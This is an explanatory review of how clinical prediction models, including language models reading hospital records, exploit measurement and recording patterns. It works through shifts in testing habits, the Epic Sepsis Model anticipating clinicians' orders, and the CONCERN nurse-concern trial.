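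The AUROC was well above 0.5 when the training and test patients came from the same region, but much lower when the researchers tested a model on patients from another region. The frequency of recording also differed substantially between hospitals. Relying on the masks would therefore help a model make predictions in one region but could cause errors in another.

Kim and colleagues compared performance within a region with the worst performance after transfer to another region, so the typical drop in performance is probably smaller. Regions also differ in their patients and treatments, not only in their recording habits, so the drop cannot be attributed to recording alone.

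### Is the pattern easier to learn?

Kim and colleagues suggest that networks probably rely on the recording pattern because it is simple and directly visible, whereas recognising an activity requires combining many noisy readings over time. They did not test this explanation, but another of their measurements fits it. They could recover the recording pattern from the outputs of a randomly initialised network before any training, with an AUROC of 0.73, while those outputs explained only 1% of the variation in the values. The two figures are on different scales, so they support the explanation only loosely.

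Some of the reliance needs no such explanation, because following the pattern is often the best strategy on the training data. Suppose that the values alone give a 90% probability of walking, 5% of climbing stairs and 5% of the other four activities together, but the pattern belongs to climbing stairs. With ρ = 0.9, recordings of climbing stairs have this pattern 90% of the time. If the exceptions are spread evenly, each other activity has it 2% of the time. If the activities are equally common, and the pattern and values are independent for a given activity, the combined weights are:

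- walking: 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.018
- climbing stairs: 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045
- the other four: 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001

The probability of climbing stairs is therefore 0.045 / 0.064 ≈ 70%. An ideal predictor would follow the recording pattern even though the values point strongly to walking. It would be wrong in the conflict cases for the same reason that it does well in training, even with no bias toward simple cues.

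One could test whether ease of learning also matters by keeping ρ fixed and making the patterns harder to tell apart, for example by giving each activity its own irregular set of time points. The patterns would be just as predictive, so an ideal predictor would follow them as often as before. If real networks followed them less often, the simplicity of the original patterns must have mattered. Reducing the noise in the sensor values would be a worse test because it would make the values both easier to learn from and more informative.

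Testing the network on conflict and neutral cases throughout training would also help. If the pattern is the easier cue, the mask-following rate should rise before accuracy on the neutral cases does. One could then compare the final rate with that of an ideal predictor, estimated from the known ρ and a network trained on random patterns, because only the excess over the ideal rate would need an explanation such as simplicity.

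### Language models and the recording pattern

Chung and colleagues designed MILM on nearly the opposite assumption. They expected the recording pattern to be a subtler signal than the values, and worried that a language model trained directly on full records would rely on the values and make little use of the pattern. They therefore left the values out of the first training stage.

Both assumptions may be right for their own data. In HAR-C, the values are short stretches of noisy sensor readings, and the researchers made the recording patterns distinct and highly predictive. In a hospital record written out as text, a radiology note may state that a patient has pneumonia, while the recording pattern is spread over hundreds of times and test names. Training probably favours whichever signal reduces the error fastest, and in hospital text that may not be the recording pattern.

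The directly trained version's weak predictions on records without values are consistent with this. The two-stage version kept most of the ability it gained in the first stage after the values returned in the second. Its largest loss was 2.7 AUROC points (on a scale of 0 to 100), for predicting a short stay in MIMIC-IV, and its score for predicting mortality in the same dataset rose slightly. A model can therefore keep a dependence it learned early after it gains access to better evidence.

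The two-stage version helped only slightly on full records. It had the higher average on both performance measures in all four prediction tasks, but never by more than the larger of the two standard deviations between runs. Its AUROC advantage for mortality was 1.4 points in eICU and 0.5 points in MIMIC-IV. Chung and colleagues suggest that the pattern matters more in eICU because its notes are mostly templates and contain less information. This is plausible, but the difference is too small to establish it.

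Chung and colleagues' test also does not show which feature of the pattern the model uses, because deleting the values leaves the times, the test names and the number of entries in place. A model that had learned only that long records belong to sicker patients would pass the test to some extent. Shuffling the times or equalising the number of entries would help to separate these possibilities.

Language models do not seem to learn much useful knowledge of recording patterns in their original training. Qwen3-4B, the model that Chung and colleagues started from, did worse than chance on eICU records without values. In *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness*, Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi (2025) tested language models without changing their weights. They asked the models for the probability that each of 500 MIMIC-IV patients would die in hospital, based on laboratory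 tests from the first 48 hours after an emergency admission to a coronary care unit. A logistic regression predicted better with the mask than without it, so the pattern contained useful information.

Kobayashi and colleagues wrote each patient's record in two ways, either omitting tests that nobody had done or listing them as "Not measured". Without further help, the models could not make use of these explicit markers. Instructions to consider the missing tests, however, could bring the stated probabilities closer to the observed outcomes. To measure this, the researchers define the gain from an instruction as

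E[KL(p* ‖ q₀) − KL(p* ‖ q₁)]

where p* is the true probability of death given the recorded values and the mask, and q₀ and q₁ are the model's probabilities without and with the instruction. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The gain can be negative, since an instruction may also push the estimates in the wrong direction.

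Adding examples of other patients and their outcomes to the prompt also brought the estimates closer to the outcomes, but sometimes made the models overconfident. A language model can therefore come to depend on the recording pattern through its prompt, without further training. A hospital that writes such a prompt, or fills it with its own past patients, may pass on its testing habits to the model as if they were general facts about illness.

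## What happens to predictions when measurement habits change?

The simulation by Groenwold is small enough to follow in full. Each of 20,000 people has a value P that a doctor may or may not measure, such as cholesterol, and a value U that never enters the record, such as the doctor's impression of the patient. Both are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The probability of the outcome is

Pr(Y = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(−5 + 3P + 5U)))

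and the probability that P is missing is

Pr(R = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(3 − 2P − 2U − 4PU)))

A person with P = U = 0.1 has a 1.5% risk of the outcome and a 93% chance of having no measurement. With P = U = 0.9, the risk is 90% and the chance of no measurement is 2%. Overall, about 34% of people have the outcome and about half lack a measurement. Recording is not at random because it depends on U.

Groenwold trained logistic regressions to predict the outcome from P. Two methods filled every gap with a constant (zero or the average) and added a missingness indicator. The other two methods were complete-case analysis, which left out everyone without a measurement, and multiple imputation. Groenwold then applied the models to 20,000 new people under four measurement habits. The table gives the c-statistic, which equals the AUROC here, and in brackets the average error of the predicted risk in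 percentage points:

| Habits when the model is used | Zero and indicator | Complete cases | Imputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.699 (−0.4) | 0.618 (−0.5) | 0.622 (−0.5) |
| Doctors measure everyone | 0.663 (+10.4) | 0.663 (+10.4) | 0.663 (−4.2) |
| Doctors measure a random half | 0.541 (−2.4) | 0.662 (+10.4) | 0.663 (−4.3) |
| Doctors measure nobody | 0.500 (−15.1) | – | – |

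A model trained and used on complete data scores 0.663. When measurement habits stay the same, the indicator model does better than this with half the measurements, because a missing measurement provides information about U.

### More measurements, worse estimates

When doctors measure everyone, the model's predictions depend only on P and rise steadily with it, so the model ranks people exactly as the complete-data model does. But the predictions are too high, averaging about 44% when 34% of people have the outcome. This is because the model learned how P relates to the outcome among people whom doctors had chosen to measure. Those people tended to have a high U, and about 48% of them had the outcome, compared with about 20% of the rest. A newly measured person with the same P but a lower U gets the same prediction.

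Complete-case analysis makes the same error without using an indicator. The doctors' habits determined which patients were in the training data, so they still affect a model that has no indicator.

The score of 0.541 under random measurement comes from comparing a random person who has the outcome with a random person who doesn't. In a quarter of such pairs, both people have a measurement, and the model ranks them correctly 66.3% of the time. In another quarter, neither has one, so the ranking is left to chance. In the remaining half, only one person has a measurement, and the model always gives that person the higher risk, which is right half the time. The average is (0.663 + 0.5 + 1 + 0) / 4 ≈ 0.541. The model overestimates the risk of measured people by about 10 points and underestimates that of unmeasured people by about 15, but these errors mostly cancel, so its average prediction is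 only 2.4 points too low.

Imputation is less safe than the table suggests. Its score of 0.663 with half the values missing matches the score on complete data, which is possible only if the imputation used the outcome, as Groenwold's did in training. The outcome isn't known at the time of prediction, and without it imputation would score about 0.58, still better than the indicator model's 0.541.

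No method is best in every situation, because the recording pattern is useful information under the old habits and misleading under new ones. *Prediction with Missing Data* describes a choice between estimating the probability of the outcome given the recorded values and the pattern of gaps, or given the recorded values alone. The first is more accurate while habits last, and a consistent estimate of the second is unaffected when they change. Such an estimate is hard to get when recording depends on U, and neither complete-case analysis nor imputation produced one in Groenwold's example. Models designed to avoid missing values can also be vulnerable to changing habits. *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values* (2025) considers decision trees that use a variable only where the training data nearly always contain it, and warns that they may do worse if staff drop the rule that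 kept it available.

Groenwold compared only large changes in habits. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, varied the testing rate gradually in a similar simulation. Half the patients were ill, and doctors tested 73% of the ill and 27% of the healthy. The two groups' test results overlapped heavily. A small increase in testing slightly improved the model's log loss, because more patients had a result, but a large increase made it worse. A decrease did more harm than an increase.

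The extremes can be calculated from the simulation's probabilities. The model's log loss is about 0.54 if doctors' testing habits stay the same, 0.68 if they test everyone and 0.81 if they test nobody. Giving every patient a 50% risk would score 0.69, so the model is hardly better than that even when every patient has a test result. Retraining it under universal testing would reduce the loss to about 0.58. Around 0.04 of the increase under universal testing is therefore unavoidable, because the doctors' choice of whom to test no longer carries information. The other 0.10 arises because the original model still treats every test as a sign of illness.

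### From the model back to the test

A model can change the measurement habits it depends on, as Groenwold illustrates with cholesterol. General practitioners rarely measure cholesterol in patients whose cardiovascular risk they consider low, so a model learns that a missing measurement means low risk. Doctors then learn that the model uses cholesterol and start to measure it in patients they would previously have skipped. The model now gives these patients the higher predictions it learned from patients whom doctors had selected for measurement, although their health has not changed. The more consistently doctors do this, the less one can infer about a patient from the presence of a measurement.

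Groenwold expects the effect to depend on whether doctors can see which variables the model uses. If software inside the record system only flags high-risk patients, staff may not know which variables it uses, and their measurement habits may stay the same. A paper score chart lists its predictors, so it is more likely to change what people measure. Software that displays the reasons for each warning would presumably have an effect more like the chart's.

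The feedback could also run in the other direction. If staff treat a low score as a reason not to test, the missing test keeps the score low and the patient stays untested.

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, add that staff may measure a model's predictors more carefully after it is introduced, and that better measurements can make its predictions worse. All this is plausible, but the evidence for this feedback is an argument illustrated with synthetic data. *Imputation and Missing Indicators for Handling Missing Longitudinal Data* also treats a model's effect on doctors as hypothetical. To demonstrate the effect, researchers would need testing rates from before and after a model's introduction, preferably with rates from wards that did not get the model for comparison.

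### How bad can it get?

Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, analyze sampling shift mathematically. Their motivating example is a health provider whose records listed 40.5% of the adults tested for COVID-19 as vaccinated, although at least 75.7% of adults in the region were. In such records, a zero can mean either "no" or "nobody asked", so adding a question about vaccination to the intake form would immediately raise the recorded rate. Van Calster and colleagues describe a similar case in which the share of patients recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from roughly 0 to 20% across clinicians, with higher rates for those who had asked more thoroughly.

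Zhou and colleagues prove that the best predictor stays the same when measurement habits change, provided that the model can see which values are missing (the mask) and that the gaps are independent of everything else or depend only on variables that are always recorded. Under these conditions, the probability of the outcome given the recorded values and the mask is the same before and after the change. This does not contradict Groenwold, whose gaps depend on the unrecorded U. The result also helps only with patterns of gaps that occurred in training.

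Without missingness indicators, there is no limit to how bad a previously optimal linear predictor can become. Zhou and colleagues prove this with two predictors that partly cancel each other out. One numerical case of their example is

X₁ = ν₁, X₂ = −3X₁ + ν₂, Y = 3X₁ + X₂ + ν₃

where the ν are independent noise terms with mean 0 and variance 1. Substituting X₂ into Y gives Y = ν₂ + ν₃, so Y has a variance of 2. While both predictors are available, the best prediction is 3X₁ + X₂, with a mean squared error of 1.

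Now suppose that staff stop recording X₁ and the software enters zero, which is also the average of X₁. The old formula then returns X₂ as its prediction of Y. Its error is 3X₁ + ν₃, so its mean squared error is 9 + 1 = 10. Predicting the average of Y for everyone would give a mean squared error of 2, and the best linear prediction from X₂, which is now 0.1·X₂, would give 1.9. If the coefficient 3 is replaced by b, the old formula's mean squared error becomes b² + 1 while the variance of Y stays at 2, so the formula can be worse than guessing the average by an arbitrarily large factor.

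The model in this example fails because it relied on a value that is now missing. This is different from learning a shortcut, which the model could not have done because its training data had no gaps. A missingness indicator would not have helped, because it would have been zero for everyone in training.

The theorem describes a worst case, and the typical damage is much smaller. Zhou and colleagues also took the predictors from three public datasets and generated artificial outcomes. They then deleted values at random, with missing rates of up to 90% that differed between training and use. Linear regression without adjustment had 5%, 11% and 27% more squared error than a model trained under the new rates.

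### Changes in real hospitals

In *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020) report the closest real test of changed testing habits. Their sepsis model, a random forest, used records from an emergency department with 278,947 patient encounters, where doctors ordered a particular test for 11% of patients. Accuracy fell only slightly when they applied the model at a second hospital in the same network, which had similar patients and a similar rate of sepsis but where doctors ordered the test for 23% of patients.

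That is less reassuring than it sounds. Only 2.1% of patients had sepsis, so a model that never predicted sepsis would be right 97.9% of the time. Accuracy could stay almost the same even if the model missed many more cases.

Subbaswamy and colleagues also searched the first hospital's data for the testing patterns that would hurt the model most, keeping the mix of ages, other demographics and sepsis fixed. The accuracy they predicted for a testing rate of 23% was close to what they observed at the second hospital. In the most harmful patterns, testing had little to do with whether a patient had sepsis. This agrees with both simulations, where testing widely did more harm than testing more patients in the same selective way.

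Larger losses have occurred, but their causes are less certain. Nestor and McDermott (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, obtained the years in which MIMIC patients received care, which the public version of the data conceals. They trained models on earlier patients and tested them on later ones. After the record-keeping system changed in 2008, the AUROC of a random forest dropped by 0.29 for mortality and 0.10 for length of stay. Splitting the patients at random, as most studies of these data do, would have hidden this drop. A new record system can change how data are stored and named even if doctors keep ordering the same tests, so this is evidence about recording in a broad sense rather than about which tests doctors order.

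Zhou and colleagues tested their corrections for differing rates of missing data on two hospitals from the eICU database, with about 3,000 and 2,700 patients, by predicting death within 48 hours. Without correction, a model trained at the first hospital had an AUROC of 0.713 there, against 0.593 for a model from the second. The loss was smaller at the second hospital, where the local model had an AUROC of 0.601 and the first hospital's model 0.576. The corrections made the transferred models worse in both directions. They assume that values go missing at random and that the hospitals have otherwise identical patients, and Zhou and colleagues think both assumptions probably failed. The losses therefore can't be attributed to recording habits alone.

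*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* links shifts in two blood tests, BNP and D-dimer, to a 0.12 drop in AUROC among patients with respiratory disease. These shifts can involve changes in test results as well as in who gets tested, so this too is only indirect evidence about measurement habits.

Calibration can also deteriorate while ranking stays about as good, as happened in Groenwold's simulation when doctors measured everyone. Van Calster and colleagues cite models of kidney injury that were trained on 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals and tracked until 2012. The c-statistic stayed near 0.75, but the models increasingly overestimated the risk. Over those years the rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% and the patients became older, so the drift could have occurred without any change in testing.

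### Kidney injury under simulated monitoring

Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction*, studied 157,323 admissions to two Korean hospitals and the intensive-care units in MIMIC-IV. They trained their models at one Korean hospital and simulated continuous monitoring by repeating predictions every 12 hours over the last 72 hours before kidney injury. They chose comparable times for patients without kidney injury. The simulation used measurements from ordinary care, so it changed how often the models made predictions but not how often staff measured the patients.

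One network, the Masked CNN, received an hourly table with zeros in the gaps, plus the mask. Another, the ITE-Transformer, received a list of readings with their times. These are the results for the versions trained to recognise kidney injury at its onset:

| | Masked CNN | ITE-Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC at the training hospital | 0.961 | 0.924 |
| AUROC at the other Korean hospital | 0.818 | 0.912 |
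| AUROC in MIMIC-IV | 0.963 | 0.962 |
| False alarms among patients without kidney injury, in monitoring | over 98.6% | 7.1–7.6% |
| Alerts per true case, in monitoring | 17.6–564 | 1.5–2.4 |

The network with the mask scored best in the ordinary test and worst in the simulated monitoring. The study does not show whether the mask caused this, because the networks differ in several other ways and the ITE-Transformer can also learn from the times and number of readings. The figure of 564 is also strange, because about 11% of patients at the Korean hospitals had kidney injury, so an alarm for every patient would give only about 9 alerts per true case. If the simulation kept roughly that proportion, the network missed nearly all the true cases while raising alarms for almost everyone else, which suggests a fault in how it handled the repeated predictions.

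The admission criteria raise a different doubt, about the high AUROCs in MIMIC-IV. Patients with kidney injury had to have stayed at least 96 hours, and the others at least 24. Three quarters of the MIMIC-IV stays in the study lasted 2.5 days or less, so the length of the record alone could separate most patients without kidney injury from those with it. The three deep-learning models, which read the record as a sequence, scored between 0.956 and 0.963 in MIMIC-IV, while the two simpler models scored 0.686 and 0.630. Lee and colleagues attribute the deep-learning models' higher scores to their ability to model change over time. These models may instead have learned that long records belong to patients with kidney injury, a pattern that the selection rule created.

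## Can a model that follows clinicians' attention tell them anything new?

A warning can come too late to help even in a hospital whose measurement habits never change. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and orders blood cultures at 14:00. The model raises the patient's risk score at 14:20 because of the order. The patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 14:46. An ordinary evaluation counts this as a correct prediction made 26 minutes early, although the doctor already suspected sepsis 20 minutes before the score rose.

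Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) studied 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis, in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they ordered blood cultures, the median order came 46 minutes before the patient met them.

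### The Epic Sepsis Model

The model under study was the Epic Sepsis Model, which the medical-records company Epic Systems sells to hospitals across the US. Its first version is a logistic regression that calculates a score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes, and its inputs include whether the patient has received antibiotics. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) had earlier evaluated the model on 38,455 stays at the same hospital and found an AUROC of 0.63, much lower than Epic had reported. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers attributed the difference to Epic's definition of sepsis, which was based on billing codes. Billing codes don't record the hour at which sepsis began, so they are a poor basis for judging whether a warning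 came in time.

Kamran and colleagues went further and discarded scores the model produced after clinicians had acted. They treated an order for blood cultures, a lactate test, antibiotics or intravenous fluids as a sign that somebody suspected sepsis. For each patient, they took the highest score before a cut-off time. They counted a score of 6 or more, the hospital's own threshold, as an alert.

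| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases with an alert | Alerts that were for sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before antibiotics or fluids | 0.55 | – | – |
| Before a lactate test or cultures | 0.49 | – | – |
| Before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of all stays, so an alert before the first order gave the staff essentially no information about a patient's risk. Among the individual orders, blood cultures mattered most. Removing everything after a culture order lowered the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, while removing everything after a fluids order lowered it only to 0.61. Doctors often order cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis, which is consistent with the model following their suspicion.

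### How much of the drop is due to copying?

An earlier cut-off also leaves the model with less information. The median patient with sepsis had 22 laboratory and medication orders at the first sign of suspicion and 79 when they met the criteria. When Kamran and colleagues compared patients with similar amounts of data, the model still did worse before the first order, though the gap narrowed as patients had more data.

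Using each patient's highest score creates another problem, because a patient with more scores has more chances of a high one. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within 5 hours of admission, which allows about 15 scores before then. The median stay without sepsis lasted 86 hours, or about 258 scores. If the scores were independent random numbers, a sepsis patient with 15 scores would have a higher maximum than a patient without sepsis with 258 scores with probability 15 / (15 + 258) ≈ 0.05. Counting the whole stay reverses the advantage, because the median stay with sepsis lasted 268 hours, or about 804 scores. Random scores would then give an AUROC of about 0.76.

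Real scores change slowly from one prediction to the next, so the effect on the published figures must be far smaller. It still inflates the 0.87 and depresses the 0.62, and it may also depress the 0.47, depending on how the study cut off the scores of patients without sepsis. The AUROC of 0.47 is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that early scores contain no information.

The best evidence of copying comes from comparing the Epic model with a simpler one that Kamran and colleagues built from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not orders. The simpler model's AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 before patients met the sepsis criteria to 0.51 before the first order, while the Epic model's fell by 0.15. Both models had less data and fewer scores before the first order, so the extra 0.06 is a better estimate of the Epic model's dependence on clinicians' actions than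 the full drop. The estimate is rough because the models differ in other ways. The simpler model's 0.51 also suggests that removing orders from the inputs isn't enough to detect sepsis before doctors do.

The strictest cut-off may exclude useful warnings. A lactate order was the first sign of suspicion in 47.1% of stays, and a doctor who orders one may wait for the result before starting antibiotics, so a warning in that interval could still speed up treatment. The relevant AUROC for this purpose is the 0.55 before antibiotics or fluids, which is still poor. Kamran and colleagues also cite a study in which patients with sepsis got antibiotics no sooner when a hospital used the model. In contrast, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a before-and-after study that reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis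 after a hospital introduced alerts. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues give that result little weight because the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and greater awareness may have added milder cases to the count.

### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022, built from decision trees that hospitals can adjust to their own data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters in four health systems, after each had tuned the model locally. They repeated the analysis with scores from before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order. Lead time here is the median interval between the alert and that order, among patients for whom the model gave a correct alert:

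| Health system | AUROC before criteria | AUROC before first order | Lead time before first order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 0.82 | 3.4 hours |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 0.92 | 0.90 | 3.2 hours |

The new version often appears to flag patients before anyone acts. It also did better than the old version at all four sites, both before patients met the criteria and before the first order. But the jump from 0.47 to 0.80 at Michigan exaggerates the improvement. The new study included patients who soon went home from the emergency department, many of whom are easy to recognise as low-risk. It also used a different definition of sepsis. Even the old version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the new study's patients.

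AUROC is also a poor measure of timeliness. When Wong, Currey and colleagues measured lead time in Oregon to the first order instead of the sepsis criteria, the median fell from 10.3 hours to 3.4 hours, but the AUROC fell by only 0.03. At least a quarter of Oregon's correct alerts came with essentially no lead over the clinicians.

The definition of sepsis causes a more basic difficulty. Wong, Currey and colleagues used Sepsis-3, an international definition that requires organ dysfunction and a suspected infection. Researchers usually identify suspected infection from a culture order combined with antibiotics, so a patient has sepsis in the data only if a clinician eventually suspected an infection. The evaluation can show that the model flagged a patient before the staff did, but it cannot count a correct alert for a patient whose infection the staff never suspected. The alerts were also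 live during the study and may have prompted some of the orders that defined the cases. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge both problems but argue that the second is probably small, because the rate of sepsis did not change and the new alerts replaced old ones.

Dutta and colleagues avoided that second problem by running a locally trained copy of the new version silently, without showing its scores to clinicians. On 198,494 encounters in the Mass General Brigham system, its AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89. Removing scores after the first culture or antibiotic order made no difference. This offers limited reassurance because the study's Sepsis-3 cases began, by definition, with a culture or antibiotics, so the cut-off removed almost nothing that the main analysis had kept.

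The first lactate order, which is not part of that starting point, is the more informative cut-off. Using it lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. Dutta and colleagues nevertheless conclude that performance did not degrade significantly before clinical recognition, which is hard to reconcile with a drop of 0.14. Part of the drop may reflect which patients were analysed rather than a shortcut. If the analysis kept mainly patients who had a lactate test, the AUROC would fall because these patients are sicker on average and harder to tell apart. The area under the precision-recall curve would rise, because its chance level is the share of patients with sepsis, and it did rise from 0.24 to 0.38 at the same cut-off.

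Clinicians may also suspect sepsis well before they order anything. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 surveyed clinicians read vignettes of eight real cases. On average, they recommended starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time. Vignette readers are probably more alert to sepsis than staff on a busy ward, so 7 hours may be too high for ordinary practice. But a model that flags sepsis 3 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time could easily flag it later than an attentive doctor would.

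### One score per patient or one every 15 minutes

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found another reason for caution about the new version in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. They tested it silently, without local tuning, on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. With one score per patient, the AUROC was 0.86. They then tested how well current scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, separately for each hour after admission. Averaged across those hours, the AUROC was 0.62 and 4% of alerts were correct, compared with 14.5% in the analysis by patient.

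Dutta and colleagues had found 0.84 with the same eight-hour horizon. Some of the difference may come from their local training, and some from the hour-by-hour comparison. In the Boston data, 72% of sepsis began within 12 hours of arrival, and the model raised far more alerts in the first two hours than later. An analysis that pools all hours rewards a model for giving new arrivals higher scores than patients who have been in hospital for days, whereas comparing only patients at the same hour of their stay removes that advantage. A doctor already knows who has just arrived, so the hour-by-hour figure is closer to what a warning adds.

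Tuttle and colleagues' model gave an alert before onset in 62% of sepsis cases, with a median lead of 2 hours. They didn't repeat the analysis with a cut-off at the first clinical order.

### Predicting from the bill

How accurate can a model be if it sees only what clinicians did? Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues trained neural networks on billing records, which list tests, drugs and procedures but contain no results, vital signs or notes. The data covered 42.9 million admissions at 973 US hospitals. The networks received demographics, details of the admission and the charges from the first calendar day. For comparison, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues used published AUROCs of models that had the full electronic record at two hospitals:

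| Outcome | First-day charges | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Long stay (about a week or more) | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

For death, the full record more than halves the ranking errors, from 11% of pairs with the charges model to 5%, although Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues call the two models' results close. The charges model had only half an hour of data for a patient who arrived at 23:30, while the full-record models had 24 hours. The gap might have been smaller with equal time.

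The comparison can't establish that the full-record models relied on clinicians' actions. Clinicians' suspicions about individual patients also don't explain all of the charges model's accuracy, since demographics and admission details alone captured most of the signal for all three outcomes. A model can learn from age and admission type alone that an 85-year-old emergency patient is at higher risk than a 30-year-old admitted for a planned operation.

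The paper also describes how a model that follows clinicians' actions can mislead them. A doctor orders a test for a dangerous condition, the result is normal, and the doctor rules the condition out. A model that relies on the order still predicts a high risk. The doctor may then investigate further to find the reason for the prediction, although it reflects only the doctor's original worry.

A less accurate model can be more useful than a more accurate one. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues are therefore too strict in some cases when they conclude that a model must beat their figures before it can guide decisions about individual patients. On the invented ward, the retest rule has an AUROC of 0.80 but identifies none of the 20 deteriorating patients whom the staff overlooked. Suppose another model uses only a heart monitor and raises an alarm for half of the deteriorating patients and a tenth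 of the others, whether or not the staff retested them. Its AUROC is only 0.70, but it raises alarms for 82 of the 740 patients without a retest. By checking those 82, the staff would find 10 of the 20 patients they had overlooked.

The relevant quantity for advice is I(Y; S | K), the information that the score S adds about the outcome Y beyond K, everything the recipient already knows. If S depends only on orders that a doctor placed, it adds nothing to that doctor's K, however well it predicts Y. In practice it might still help a tired doctor who has weighed the facts badly. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest that such models could help administrators plan staffing, since an administrator's K doesn't include what each doctor suspects.

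### Passing on a nurse's concern

A system called CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs) applies the same idea at the bedside. Nurses who worry about a patient check on them more often and at unusual times. CONCERN is designed to use this recording pattern, including the frequency and timing of assessments, to calculate an hourly risk score for the whole care team, as Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* describes.

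Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues published a trial of the system in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)* lists it as a pragmatic cluster-randomised trial, in which researchers assign whole groups of patients to the intervention or to usual care under ordinary working conditions. Assigning groups is useful here because a team that sees scores for some of its patients might also change how it treats the rest. The trial lasted a year and covered 60,893 hospital encounters in 74 clinical units across two health systems, with CONCERN used in about half of the encounters. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%* reports that the risk of death was 35.6% lower with the system, stays were 11.2% shorter and the risk of sepsis was 7.5% lower. According to AMIA, a professional association for medical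 informatics, the average stay fell by more than half a day.

The reduction in deaths is relative, so if 20 of every 1,000 patients died under usual care, it would mean about 7 fewer deaths per 1,000. This effect is surprisingly large for a system that only displays a score, so a replication in other hospitals would be valuable. The trial is also less precise than its number of encounters suggests, because it included only 74 units, and patients on the same unit share staff and routines.

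The sepsis result deserves less weight than the other two. The trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, lists deaths, length of stay, cardiac arrests, unplanned transfers to intensive care and readmissions as its targets, but not sepsis. Whether sepsis is recorded can also depend on which tests staff order, and a warning system may change which tests they order.

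In a commentary on the trial, Liu advised hospitals to add intensive-care capacity before adopting such a system. If earlier warnings lead to more transfers, this advice makes sense, and part of the benefit would depend on free beds.

The trial compared CONCERN with usual care, so it tested the whole system, including the display and the extra attention it attracts. It doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the nurses' recording patterns. Measuring that would require a third group of units with the same display but a score based on vital signs alone. KMWorld's *Tacit knowledge contributes to better hospital patient outcomes* reports that CONCERN detected deterioration up to 42 hours earlier than models based on physiological measurements. That figure is the best case, and early detection doesn't by itself show that the recording patterns caused the drop in deaths.

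### Why another person's worry can be news

CONCERN and the first Epic model both use traces of clinicians' attention, but CONCERN passes this information to people who may not already have it. According to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*, which sets out the thinking behind CONCERN, nurses record their concerns throughout the chart, for example in comments beside the vital signs, but other staff rarely read these entries. On paper, a nurse could circle a value in red or put a coloured sheet at the front of the chart, but electronic records lack an equally visible signal. A doctor who sees a high CONCERN score may therefore learn for the first time that a nurse is worried.

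A nurse may benefit from a score even when it only reflects a concern they already have. *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* describes how nurses can find it hard to explain or justify a concern when the vital signs haven't changed. A shared score gives them something to point to when they ask a doctor to come. The score is then useful because it helps persuade a colleague to act, which AUROC does not measure.

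A score based on nurses' attention is least useful for patients no nurse is worried about. If such a patient deteriorates unnoticed, the nurses' routine doesn't change and the score stays low, which might falsely reassure a doctor. The trial's lower death rate suggests that this harm was small compared with the benefit, at least on average. Scores based on vital signs or continuous monitoring could detect deterioration in some of these patients.

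The first Epic model could be useful for the same reason. An alert that follows a culture order gives no new information to the doctor who placed the order, but the pharmacist who prepares antibiotics or a rapid-response team elsewhere in the building may not know about the order. A hospital could send the alerts to them instead and measure whether patients get antibiotics sooner. It should also compare the model with a simple notification that a doctor has ordered cultures, which might work just as well.

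## How can one tell whether a given model relies on the recording pattern?

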